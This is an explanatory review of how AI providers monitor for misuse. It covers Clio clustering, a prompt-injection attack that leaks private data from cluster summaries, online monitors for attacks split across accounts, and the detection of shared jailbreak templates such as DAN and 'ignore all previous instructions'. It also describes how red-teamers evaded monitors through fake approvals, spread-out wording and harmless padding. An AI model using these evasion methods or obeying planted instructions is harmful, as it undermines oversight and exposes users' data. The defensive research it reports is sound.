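The auditing model rates text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and 3 or more is acceptable. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original text scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, that share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The auditing model was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples written to test it.

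When investigating abuse, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, because they would hide an abuser with three accounts. It can also trace a cluster back to its accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results.

### The abuse that Clio exposed

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases. The first is the search-engine spam network that Anthropic banned. It appeared in Clio as a large cluster of requests for keywords on one topic, sent from many accounts, and no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's summary of the work dates the discovery to late September 2024.

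The second cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic's rules forbid such content, but the company does not usually ban an account for one violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together.

In the third case, an unusually large amount of traffic came from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

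Some abusers used formats that a text-matching search would have missed, but the summaries of their conversations were still similar. A suspicious cluster was only the start of each investigation. Many marketing agencies also ask for search-engine keywords, so a cluster of their requests could have nearly the same title as the spam network's. Anthropic therefore has staff review the conversations and accounts, and as of 2024 it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

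Clio can also help when a provider doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and clustered that version's conversations to look for harms that earlier tests had missed. Before the US elections that November, it also clustered political conversations. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

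### Finding the mistakes of other classifiers

Clustering can also show where a provider's existing safety classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were useful for finding classifier errors.

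Clusters with many flags but low ratings pointed to false alarms. For example, the classifiers often flagged job seekers' requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. They also flagged programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to missed violations. The classifiers often failed to flag sexually explicit text when the user asked to have it translated. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

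The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, though they are sometimes wrong. On 200 conversations, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. That is good enough to pick out whole clusters for review, but the comparison would miss any mistake that Claude and the classifiers share.

### Wider use and attacks on privacy

Most published uses of Clio since 2024 have been research on how people use AI. In 2025, Anthropic applied it to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude. Several other providers have built similar systems. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot programme in which outside researchers used Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to study Claude conversations, and published the resulting cluster descriptions.

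Publication makes the privacy steps more important, and the original tests covered only ordinary conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make Clio reveal something private. They ran their own copy of the system on public WildChat conversations, with invented medical ones added. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that would join the target's cluster. These contained hidden instructions meant to make Clio's models include the target's illness in the cluster description.

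The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when it produced an answer, it was almost always right. The minimum cluster size gave little protection because the planted conversations counted towards the minimum. The auditing model failed to catch major leaks.

The attack is harder in practice. It works only if the target's conversation is among those analysed. The experiment ensured that it was, but a service that analyses a random sample might leave it out. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the dataset grew to 100,000 conversations, and Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations on a real service.

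Anthropic's pilot included an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover attacks by a person who can both plant conversations and read the results, such as a researcher in the programme or someone who knows one.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced Clio's precautions with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much any one conversation can affect the published report. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, let M be the process that produces the report, and let E be any set of possible reports. The guarantee is

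Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding one conversation can raise the probability of any particular report by at most about 11%, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the cluster centres and sizes, then dropping clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts as well. The model that writes the cluster description receives only the most common keywords, never the conversations. A planted instruction could therefore do little more than change its own conversation's keywords. The ε of the whole process is the sum of the ε values for the three noisy steps.

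Because the guarantee protects individual conversations, a campaign spanning thousands of them could still appear in the report. But Urania cannot reveal which conversations belong to which cluster without breaking the guarantee. A provider could learn that a campaign exists but would need another method to find the accounts behind it.

### Why live traffic needs a different algorithm

Batch clustering finds abuse after it has happened, and by then an attack on a computer network may already be complete. In one campaign Anthropic uncovered in 2025, attackers used its coding tool against about thirty organizations and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic found the pattern only later, by combining evidence from separate sessions.

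Repeating the clustering for every new request would be far too slow. Comparing every pair of N earlier conversations takes about d × N² operations, where d is the number of values in each embedding. With 100,000 conversations and 1,000 values per embedding, that is 10 trillion operations per request. (K-means avoids comparing all pairs, but each pass still compares every conversation with every cluster centre.) Comparing only the new request with all the earlier conversations takes d × N operations, or 100 million in this example, and that number grows as traffic accumulates.

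In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compare each new request only with the centres of existing clusters, which takes about d × M operations for M clusters. In the same example, 1,000 clusters would require 1 million operations, a hundredth of the number needed to check every earlier conversation.

### How the online monitor works

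The monitor handles each request in seven steps:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector **e**.
3. The monitor finds the cluster whose centre **c**_j has the largest dot product with **e**.
4. If even that value is below a set threshold, the monitor opens a new cluster with **e** as its centre. Otherwise it adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts the centre.
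5. It saves the text and score in the cluster's buffer, a short list ranked from most to least suspicious. It uses hashes to remove exact duplicates.
6. It decides whether the evidence justifies a closer look.
7. If so, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious entries in the buffer, and allows or refuses the request.

A request triggers the closer look if its own score is high, but not high enough for the monitor to refuse it outright. The closer look also happens when moderately suspicious requests from different sessions have built up in the cluster. To detect this, the monitor adds the k highest scores in the buffer and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score, so one alarming message can't trigger a review of the whole cluster.

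Suppose a monitor refuses single requests that score above 0.8, and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores add up to more than 1.8. Four accounts send requests that fall in the same cluster and score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Each score is too low for a refusal, but they add up to 2.0, so the language model reads the requests together. It is instructed to give more weight to suspicious steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within one session.

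The final review uses the most resources, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of traffic, the monitor added almost no delay compared with one that reads each conversation separately.

### Results on simulated campaigns

Brown and colleagues hid 50 simulated cyberattacks, each split across several accounts, in a stream of legitimate conversations. They repeated the test five times with different legitimate traffic. For comparison, they used a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time and was based on the same language model. An attack counted as caught, and a legitimate conversation as a false positive, if the monitor refused any of its requests.

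| Legitimate conversations per harmful one | Online clustering monitor | Single-conversation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1% to 87.2% caught, with 2.35% to 3.09% false positives | 75.0% caught, with 2.72% false positives |
| 100 | 65.8% caught, with 1.47% false positives | 55% caught, with 1.47% false positives |
| 100, with looser thresholds | 85.0% caught, with 4.30% false positives | 9.01% false positives needed to catch as many |

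Clustering helped at both ratios. It also caught campaigns sooner. Brown and colleagues' measure of time to detection was 25.4 attacker steps for clustering with the looser thresholds, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught only 68.3% of campaigns.

Part of the drop from over 80% to 65.8% comes from the lower false-positive rate rather than from the tenfold increase in legitimate traffic. When the monitor was allowed more false alarms, it caught 85.0% of campaigns even at 100 to one. However, Brown and colleagues find that its advantage narrows as the volume of legitimate traffic becomes very large.

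False alarms would be a serious problem for a real provider. With 100 legitimate conversations for every harmful one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations has 27,200 legitimate ones, and a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 of them. On a large service, legitimate conversations outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to one.

The legitimate traffic in the test came from published records of coding agents and web assistants, which may be easier to tell from an attack than a provider's real traffic. Brown and colleagues also classed security exercises as forbidden, to test the monitor on realistic tasks without real victims. On an actual service, thirty students might work on the same security exercise in one evening. Their requests would come from different accounts, look suspicious and land in the same cluster, a pattern that the monitor treats as strong evidence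 of an attack.

### Jailbreaks reused across accounts

Brown and colleagues then had six people try to defeat the monitor over two months. The testers could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments and made more than 100,000 attempts using 1,159 user IDs.

The monitor's designers built it to detect attacks divided among accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. When a jailbreak failed, the testers usually changed it slightly and tried again, often under another ID. The variants fell into the same clusters, so the reviewing model could read several versions together. Where attackers copy a template almost word for word, measures of text overlap can find the copies with less computation.

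The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. As activity built up within the same conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

Some testers tried to manipulate the reviewing model by putting fake approvals and fake classifier results in their messages, much as the attack on Clio planted instructions for its summarizing models. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. Any detector that uses a language model to read logs is vulnerable to this, because abusers write part of what the model reads.

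The testers also found that changes in vocabulary could spread one campaign across several neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor check a set of related clusters for each request. Clio's summaries would probably remove some of these differences in wording, but summarising every live request would add time and cost.

A second weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries reduced the problem. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

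### Keeping a history for each user

If an abuser uses only one account, a provider can skip clustering and look through that account's history. In the simplest version, a model reads the user's last few dozen prompts. A user can defeat this check, even unintentionally, by sending many harmless prompts between the harmful ones.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead keep the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history, however old they are. If 20 of a user's 400 prompts are harmful and evenly spread, the last 30 prompts would contain one or two of them, while a perfect ranking would put all 20 in the top 30.

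They tested this on simulated users who sent between 10 and 400 prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users' histories. With a much smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Finding a pattern in 30 separate prompts seems to require a fairly capable model.

Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably. One likely reason is that anyone who sends enough prompts will eventually send 30 that look a little odd, so the histories of heavy users and abusers become harder to tell apart.

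### Magnet: counting what a user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what the model has given a user and ignores what the user claims to want it for. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. Phishing, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components it contains, producing a row of ones and zeros, **v**_j, for session j.

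Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR:

**V** = **v**_1 OR **v**_2 OR … OR **v**_n

A component counts as obtained if it appears in any session. Suppose an attack has five components and a user's three sessions give 10000, 00100 and 10010. The combined record is 10110, so the user has obtained three of the five components. Magnet flags the user when this share reaches a threshold the provider chooses. Repeated requests and unrelated conversations do not change the record.

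Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 simulated user histories. They compared it with a detector that judges each session separately, and with one that picks out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judges them together. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score that is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% |
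| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the 20-message method is small, but its detection rate fell less when one attack session's messages filled the history. With 25 copies of that session, Magnet's rate fell from 73% to 66%, and the 20-message method's fell from 59% to 43%.

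Magnet's record never shrinks, so over long periods it could wrongly flag legitimate users. A web developer may ask for a login page, a password-reset email and hosting instructions for ordinary work, and these requests closely match the components of a phishing attack. Since Magnet ignores stated intentions, it would need other evidence to clear the developer. The test doesn't show how often this would happen, because its legitimate examples came from WildChat and from failed attack attempts.

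The method also covers only attacks that experts have described in advance, and it fails if the abuser spreads the work over several accounts. But the record is tiny, so a provider could in principle keep it after deleting the conversations, though even a row of ones and zeros about a person's past requests is sensitive.

### Retrieving requests with the same goal

Clio and the online monitor both group requests by how similar their texts or summaries are, so they can miss that requests on different topics belong to one project. For example, someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and an ordinary embedding would place these questions far apart.

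In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same goal. They trained it on pairs of questions from the same larger task, with questions from other tasks as contrasting examples. For each new request, their system retrieves the closest earlier ones from all sessions, and a second language model judges the whole set.

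On reworded questions, the ten closest results contained on average 64.9% of the other questions from the same task, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose embedding model tested, which is more than 25 times larger. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, increasing the number of retrieved requests from one to five raised the detection rate for harmful tasks from 52.1% to 74.1%, while precision stayed at about 91%.

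Liao and colleagues then hid the questions among 50,000 real user messages from WildChat. The top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time, so the unrelated traffic did little to reduce accuracy. When they added questions that looked similar but served other goals, the figure fell to 77.2%. With these similar questions and other interference added, the five embedding models found a match for only 51% to 62% of the harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of the harmless ones.

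A wrong match can also hurt an innocent user. If the system retrieves unrelated questions and the judging model treats them as parts of one plan, it may infer a harmful goal that nobody had. Liao and colleagues therefore propose the method for choosing cases for further review. It requires the provider to keep a searchable store of past requests. Statistical tests that look for groups of accounts with unusual queries can work without reconstructing a goal, but they give a reviewer less information.

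## Finding copies of the same jailbreak template

People put different payloads into the same jailbreak template, so a system that sorts conversations by topic, as Clio usually does, may scatter the copies across many clusters. But the copies share most of their wording. A detector that finds this shared wording can reduce thousands of prompts to one text, which a reviewer needs to judge only once.

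Most methods for finding copies of a jailbreak template come from work on web pages and training data, where duplicates waste storage and computing time. They find copied text with little computation if the template is long and the copier changes little of it. They don't distinguish jailbreaks from other templates, and the most common templates in public chat logs are harmless.

### Exact hashing

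A hash of the whole prompt finds only identical copies, so it misses copies with a different payload. Hashing part of the prompt works better. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked for WildChat conversations with exactly the same first 500 characters, and counted the text as a template if at least 100 conversations began with it. This test finds copies whose payloads differ after the first 500 characters. It misses copies that differ earlier, whether because the payload comes first, the template is shorter than 500 characters, or someone changed a letter.

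Matching prompts on a shorter opening catches more templates but also groups unrelated prompts together. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, by dropping conversations whose first message had the same first or last 25 characters as another. The aim was to remove scripted prompts, but the rule also treats any two requests that begin "Write a Python function to" as copies.

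Hashing is the cheapest method at any scale, because each prompt needs only one lookup in a table.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

To measure partial copying, a detector can break each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words. The three-word shingles of "answer as a friendly parrot" are "answer as a", "as a friendly" and "a friendly parrot". A text of n words has n − 2 of them. Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

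J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two people use the same 300-word template, which tells the model to answer as a ship's parrot. One adds a 15-word question about bread at the end, and the other adds a 15-word question about owls. Each prompt has 315 words and therefore 313 three-word shingles. Of these, 298 lie entirely inside the template, and the other 15 contain at least one word of the question. If no shingle repeats within a prompt and the two prompts share only the template's shingles, their similarity is 298/(298 + 15 + 15) = 298/328, or about 0.91.

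With a 30-word template and the same questions, the prompts share 28 of 58 shingles, so their similarity is only 0.48. Both people copied the whole template, but the similarity is low because the payload now makes up a third of each prompt. Long payloads cause the same problem. Two copies of the 300-word template with 150-word payloads have a similarity of about 0.50.

A provider that already has the template can avoid this by measuring what share of the template's shingles appear in a prompt. This share is 100% for an unaltered copy, regardless of the payload's length.

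Changing one word in the template alters up to three shingles. If the parrot's name occurs 20 times, spaced well apart, and the second person changes it, the long pair's similarity falls from 0.91 to 0.61. A thorough paraphrase leaves few shingles intact, and a translation leaves almost none.

Shingles can also consist of characters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer used seven-character shingles to remove duplicates from its training data. Character shingles suit languages written without spaces, and a typing error changes a smaller share of them than of word shingles.

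Comparing every pair of prompts is the expensive part. A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash shrinks each prompt's shingles to a short signature, and locality-sensitive hashing uses the signatures to pick out pairs worth comparing:

1. Apply a hash function to every shingle in a prompt, and keep only the smallest result.
2. Do the same with 99 other hash functions. The 100 smallest results form the signature.
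3. Cut the signature into 20 bands of five values each.
4. For each band, put prompts with the same five values into one bucket.
5. Calculate the exact Jaccard similarity only for prompts that share a bucket.

The signature works because the chance that two prompts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J. Each of the 328 shingles in the long pair is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the two prompts' results match if that shingle is one of the 298 they share. The proportion of matching values in two signatures therefore estimates J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which used the method on about 1.08 million web documents, gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/k) for k hash functions. With 100 functions and a similarity of 0.48, the standard error is about 0.05.

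*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the chance that a pair shares a bucket. If the similarity is s, two prompts agree on all five values in a band with probability s⁵. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s⁵, and in all 20 bands with probability (1 − s⁵)²⁰. The chance of a comparison is therefore

P(s) = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

For the 300-word template, s⁵ is about 0.62, and the chance of missing the pair is a few in a billion. For the 30-word template, s⁵ is about 0.026, and P, the chance of finding the pair, is only 0.41.

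The number of bands and the number of values in each determine which templates a provider can find. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight values to clean training data. A provider using that setting would compare a pair with similarity 0.48 only about 4% of the time. With 50 bands of two values, it would almost always compare such a pair, but it would also compare about 39% of pairs with similarity 0.1, and most of the reduction in computation would disappear.

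The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that the exact check in the last step removes false matches but cannot recover a pair that never shared a bucket. These missed pairs matter less for popular templates than one might expect from the 0.41. If the provider already holds many copies of the 30-word template with different payloads, a new copy has about a 92% chance of sharing a bucket with at least one of them. The other 8% are missed because the new payload supplies at least one value in every band.

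### SimHash

SimHash compresses a prompt further, usually to 64 bits. It hashes each shingle to a string of ones and zeros, then takes a majority vote at each position. If three shingles have the hashes 1011, 1001 and 0011, the fingerprint is 1011. Replacing the last hash with 0110 still gives 1011, so a small edit may leave the fingerprint unchanged. A detector counts the positions at which two fingerprints differ, a number called the Hamming distance.

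On average, the two copies of the 300-word template would differ in about 6 of 64 bits, the copies of the 30-word template in about 18, and unrelated prompts in about 32. A limit of three differing bits would usually miss even the long pair. A limit of 18 would catch about half of the short pairs, but it would also match about one in 3,000 unrelated pairs, producing more than 100 million false matches among a million prompts.

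Fingerprints take very little space to store and very little compute to compare, and banding works here too. *Institutional Books* (2026) splits 144-bit fingerprints of book illustrations into six bands of 24 bits. Two fingerprints that differ in five bits or fewer must match in at least one band, since five differing bits can affect at most five bands.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Software usually counts characters, but counting words is easier here. Each pair of parrot prompts differs by 15 words, so the similarity is 1 − 15/315 = 0.95 for the long template and 1 − 15/45 = 0.67 for the short one. Changing the parrot's name in 20 places as well lowers the long template's similarity only to 0.89.

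Edit distance is less effective at detecting copies when text has been moved. If someone moves the first 100 words of the 300-word template to the end, the edit distance is about 200 words, which gives a similarity of 0.33. The Jaccard similarity remains 0.99 because the move breaks only two shingles.

The standard algorithm takes about four million steps to compare two prompts of 2,000 characters. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was able to compare all pairs of the 1,405 jailbreaks it collected online because that took just under a million comparisons. A provider needs a faster method to select candidate pairs first. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) finds candidates with MinHash, then accepts those with an edit similarity above 0.8, a threshold that the 30-word pair would not meet.

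### Embedding similarity

Embeddings are the main way to recognize a paraphrased template, and those from a multilingual model can also match a translation. But similar embeddings do not prove copying. Shen and colleagues found that most of the jailbreaks they studied had embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character.

A very strict similarity threshold avoids some false matches but loses much of the advantage over exact matching. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared exactly in January. Including near-matches, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, raised the figure only to 9%.

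| Method | New payload | Changed names | Paraphrase | Translation | Cost at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of whole prompt | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | One lookup per prompt |
| Hash of opening | Catches if payload comes later | Misses if the name is in the opening | Misses | Misses | One lookup per prompt |
| Shingles with Jaccard | Catches if template is much longer than payload | Usually catches | Mostly misses | Misses | Every pair |
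| MinHash with banding | As above, but misses some pairs by chance | Usually catches | Mostly misses | Misses | About 100 numbers per prompt and few comparisons |
| SimHash | Catches long templates | Catches a few changes | Mostly misses | Misses | 64 bits per prompt |
| Edit distance | Catches if template is much longer than payload | Catches | Mostly misses | Misses | Every pair, slowly |
| Embeddings | Often catches, but payload's topic interferes | Catches | Often catches | Often catches with a multilingual model | One neural-network run per prompt, plus a search |

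A sensible order is to hash first, run MinHash on what remains, and save edit distance and embeddings for smaller sets.

### Separating the template from the payload

Once a detector has a group of copies, it can look for the parts that stay the same. Consider three harmless prompts:

- "You are Captain Oak, a cheerful parrot. Answer in rhyme: how do I bake bread?"
- "You are Captain Oak, a cheerful parrot. Answer in rhyme: why is the sky blue?"
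- "You are Captain Elm, a cheerful parrot. Answer in rhyme: what do owls eat?"

Lining up the prompts gives the template "You are Captain [name], a cheerful parrot. Answer in rhyme: [anything]". A rule based on this template would match a fourth prompt that used it to ask about any subject, but not a question about bread without the parrot instructions.

Email providers have long written such rules against spam. Prasse, Sawade and colleagues (2012) automated the work for an email service in *Learning to Identify Regular Expressions that Describe Email Campaigns*. Their program first aligns a batch of messages into fixed text and wildcards, then replaces each wildcard with a narrower pattern that fits the examples, such as a two-digit number or a choice between two words. It chooses among the possible rules using a model trained on rules that human experts had written. The result is a regular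 expression, a text pattern in a standard notation that software can check quickly. Finding the best alignment is fast for two messages, but the time grows exponentially with the number of messages, so practical programs align them a pair at a time.

For a jailbreak rule, this method should be changed to leave the payload slot broad, because narrowing it would limit the rule to the topics seen so far. The examples also need varied payloads. If all three people had asked about bread, the program would have treated "bread" as part of the template.

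Counting shingles is a simpler alternative. In 50 copies with different payloads, a shingle from the template appears about 50 times and a shingle from a payload about once. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted seven-word runs in the opening messages of WildChat conversations, and its researchers then read the most frequent ones to identify templates. *InfoShield* (2021), a tool for finding small groups of near-identical advertisements and tweets, automatically marks the shared phrases and the slots where the text varies.

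A language model can separate a jailbreak template from its payload even when the detector has only one copy. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o-mini a few worked examples, then asked it for the template with a placeholder and, separately, for the payload. Asking for both helps because either answer can make up for a mistake in the other. The model separated them correctly 95% of the time.

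Models can write the matching rules too. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote regular expressions from a few observed jailbreaks and many generated imitations, then revised them to avoid matching a set of harmless prompts. When the model was given one example of each of six attack strategies, its rules cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies more than fifteenfold. The rules lost much more of their effect on altered versions of the attacks than a retrained classifier did.

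Rules built from single phrases are less reliable. Piet and colleagues noticed that a few stock phrases, such as "if you have understood", often appeared in reusable jailbreaks. They searched for these phrases in a collection of prompts that other researchers had already labelled as jailbreaks. They read the 318 matches and confirmed 223 (70%) as reusable jailbreaks. Precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where most people who write such a phrase aren't attempting a jailbreak.

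### How chains of matches merge unrelated groups

Pairwise matches still have to be grouped into clusters. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* follows a common practice and puts two texts in the same cluster if any chain of matches connects them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common.

Revisions can form such a chain. Suppose ten people in turn each rewrite a different 30-word block of the 300-word parrot template. Each version has a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with the one before, but the first and last versions share no text. Putting them all in one group may help a researcher trace the template's history, but a provider that bans accounts by group could punish users of the last version for what people did with the first.

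A second cause is bridges, which are prompts that link unrelated families. If someone pastes two unrelated 300-word templates into one prompt, its similarity to each is about 0.50. That prompt doesn't link the two families at a threshold of 0.8, but a provider that lowers the threshold to 0.45 to catch the 30-word template will merge them.

One remedy is to compare each new prompt with a single representative of each group. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) first sorted extortion emails this way, then merged groups whose representatives had similar endings, because those emails end with the payment instructions. Comparing endings would work poorly for jailbreaks that put the payload last. Shen and colleagues instead used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so a single link between two families is less likely to merge them.

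### Harmless templates

Copied text is very common in public chat logs. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran exact hashing and MinHash on the same WildChat prompts, and MinHash found more than five times as many duplicates. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash on the full WildChat release of a million conversations and discarded nearly half of them.

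| Source | Data | What counts as a copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelpe | 13,197 WildChat prompts | Identical text | 5.8% |
| Schelpe | The same prompts | Jaccard threshold of 0.9, three-word shingles | 31.3% |
| *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* | About 990,000 WildChat conversations | MinHash match, four-word shingles | About 47% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | WildChat-4.8M, a later release | Same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations | 39% |
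| Schneider and colleagues | 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M | Frequent exact repeats, or same first or last 25 characters | 62% |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | 197,217 Chatbot Arena conversations | Repeats removed by de-duplication | 20% on average |

The rates differ mainly because they are based on different rules, and none of them measures abuse. The most common template that Hicke and Tomlinson found, with about 200,000 copies, sets up a playful chatbot for a gaming group. The second asks for image descriptions to use with Midjourney, a picture generator, and is the kind of prompt that people copy from online guides. Others ask the model to convert recipe ingredients to a standard format or label names in financial text. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024, when programs seem to have been using the free service as if it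 were an API.

Three of those ten open by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase well known from jailbreaks. One is used to write film descriptions in Russian, and the other two to process job advertisements. Together they account for almost 73,000 conversations, and a rule that matched only this phrase would flag them all.

Business traffic probably contains even more repetition, because an application often wraps each user's request in the same long instructions. Any two 15-word requests inside the same 500-word wrapper have a similarity of about 0.94, so a jailbreak sent through the application would look like a copy of its harmless traffic. If the provider can recognize wrappers and system prompts, removing them before the comparison solves both problems.

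Classroom exercises are harder to remove in advance. When a teacher gives students a page of instructions to paste above their own answers, their prompts have the same structure as copies of a jailbreak template, with one template and many payloads.

Someone therefore has to judge what each template does, but there are far fewer templates than prompts. In WildChat-4.8M, 774 templates cover 39% of the data, so a reviewer could judge the templates behind all of that traffic in 774 decisions. Even after clearing a template, the provider has to check the text that fills its slot, because a harmful request inside the parrot template is still harmful.

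## How jailbreak templates spread and how detectors keep up

Once a reviewer confirms that a template is a jailbreak, a provider can search its usage log for other copies. The provider can see how many accounts are sending the template, how fast that number is growing and whether the wording is changing. People share templates, so hundreds of accounts can send the same attack after one forum post. Popular templates also change over time, so a detector trained on old ones misses more and more of the new ones.

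The most detailed evidence on how jailbreak templates spread comes from public forums in 2023. Later experiments show that a detector can keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks if it is retrained every week, even without new human labels. Completely new kinds of jailbreak are harder to catch, and laboratories combine several ways of finding and blocking them.

### From Reddit and Discord to websites

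Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by the tags that users had given them, then checked the extracted text by hand. They found 1,405 jailbreaks.

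They then linked jailbreaks with an edit similarity above 0.5 and sorted them into 131 groups, which they call communities.

About 91% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts. These small communities lasted 42 days on average, with two accounts sharing their prompts on two sources. The larger communities lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts sharing their prompts on seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further because people keep copying and adapting them. However, a community that lasts longer has more time to collect variants, so size and lifetime would be correlated to some extent even if effectiveness played no part.

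The earliest large community of jailbreak prompts grew out of "DAN", short for "do anything now", a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. It first appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts from a community usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after the community first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

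Prompts in some communities spread much more slowly. Those in one community that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord users had asked one another not to post such prompts publicly because they feared detection. A provider could therefore have copies of a template in its log months before its staff could find the text on a public site.

From September 2023, websites contributed more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and several communities started on them. But part of this shift may come from how users tagged their prompts. When Piet and colleagues re-examined 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the project's dataset, they kept only about a third as reusable templates. They rejected 1,036 as single-purpose role-play scenarios, all from FlowGPT, the largest of the websites.

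Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

These figures count posts. A template that 24 accounts posted might have had a hundred users or a hundred thousand, and only the providers' logs could show how many.

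### Later evidence on how people use jailbreaks

In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of respondents had intentionally jailbroken a chatbot. Common reasons were curiosity about the chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting information it had refused to give. Many people who paste a jailbreak template may therefore intend no serious harm.

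Jailbreaks make up a much smaller share of messages. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 WildChat prompts from 2023, generated a reply to each with the open model Mistral-7B, and read the 1,200 prompts whose replies a toxicity filter had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of all the prompts. The true share was probably higher, because this search would miss any jailbreak that failed on Mistral. The two results are compatible, since someone who has tried a jailbreak once may have sent thousands of ordinary messages.

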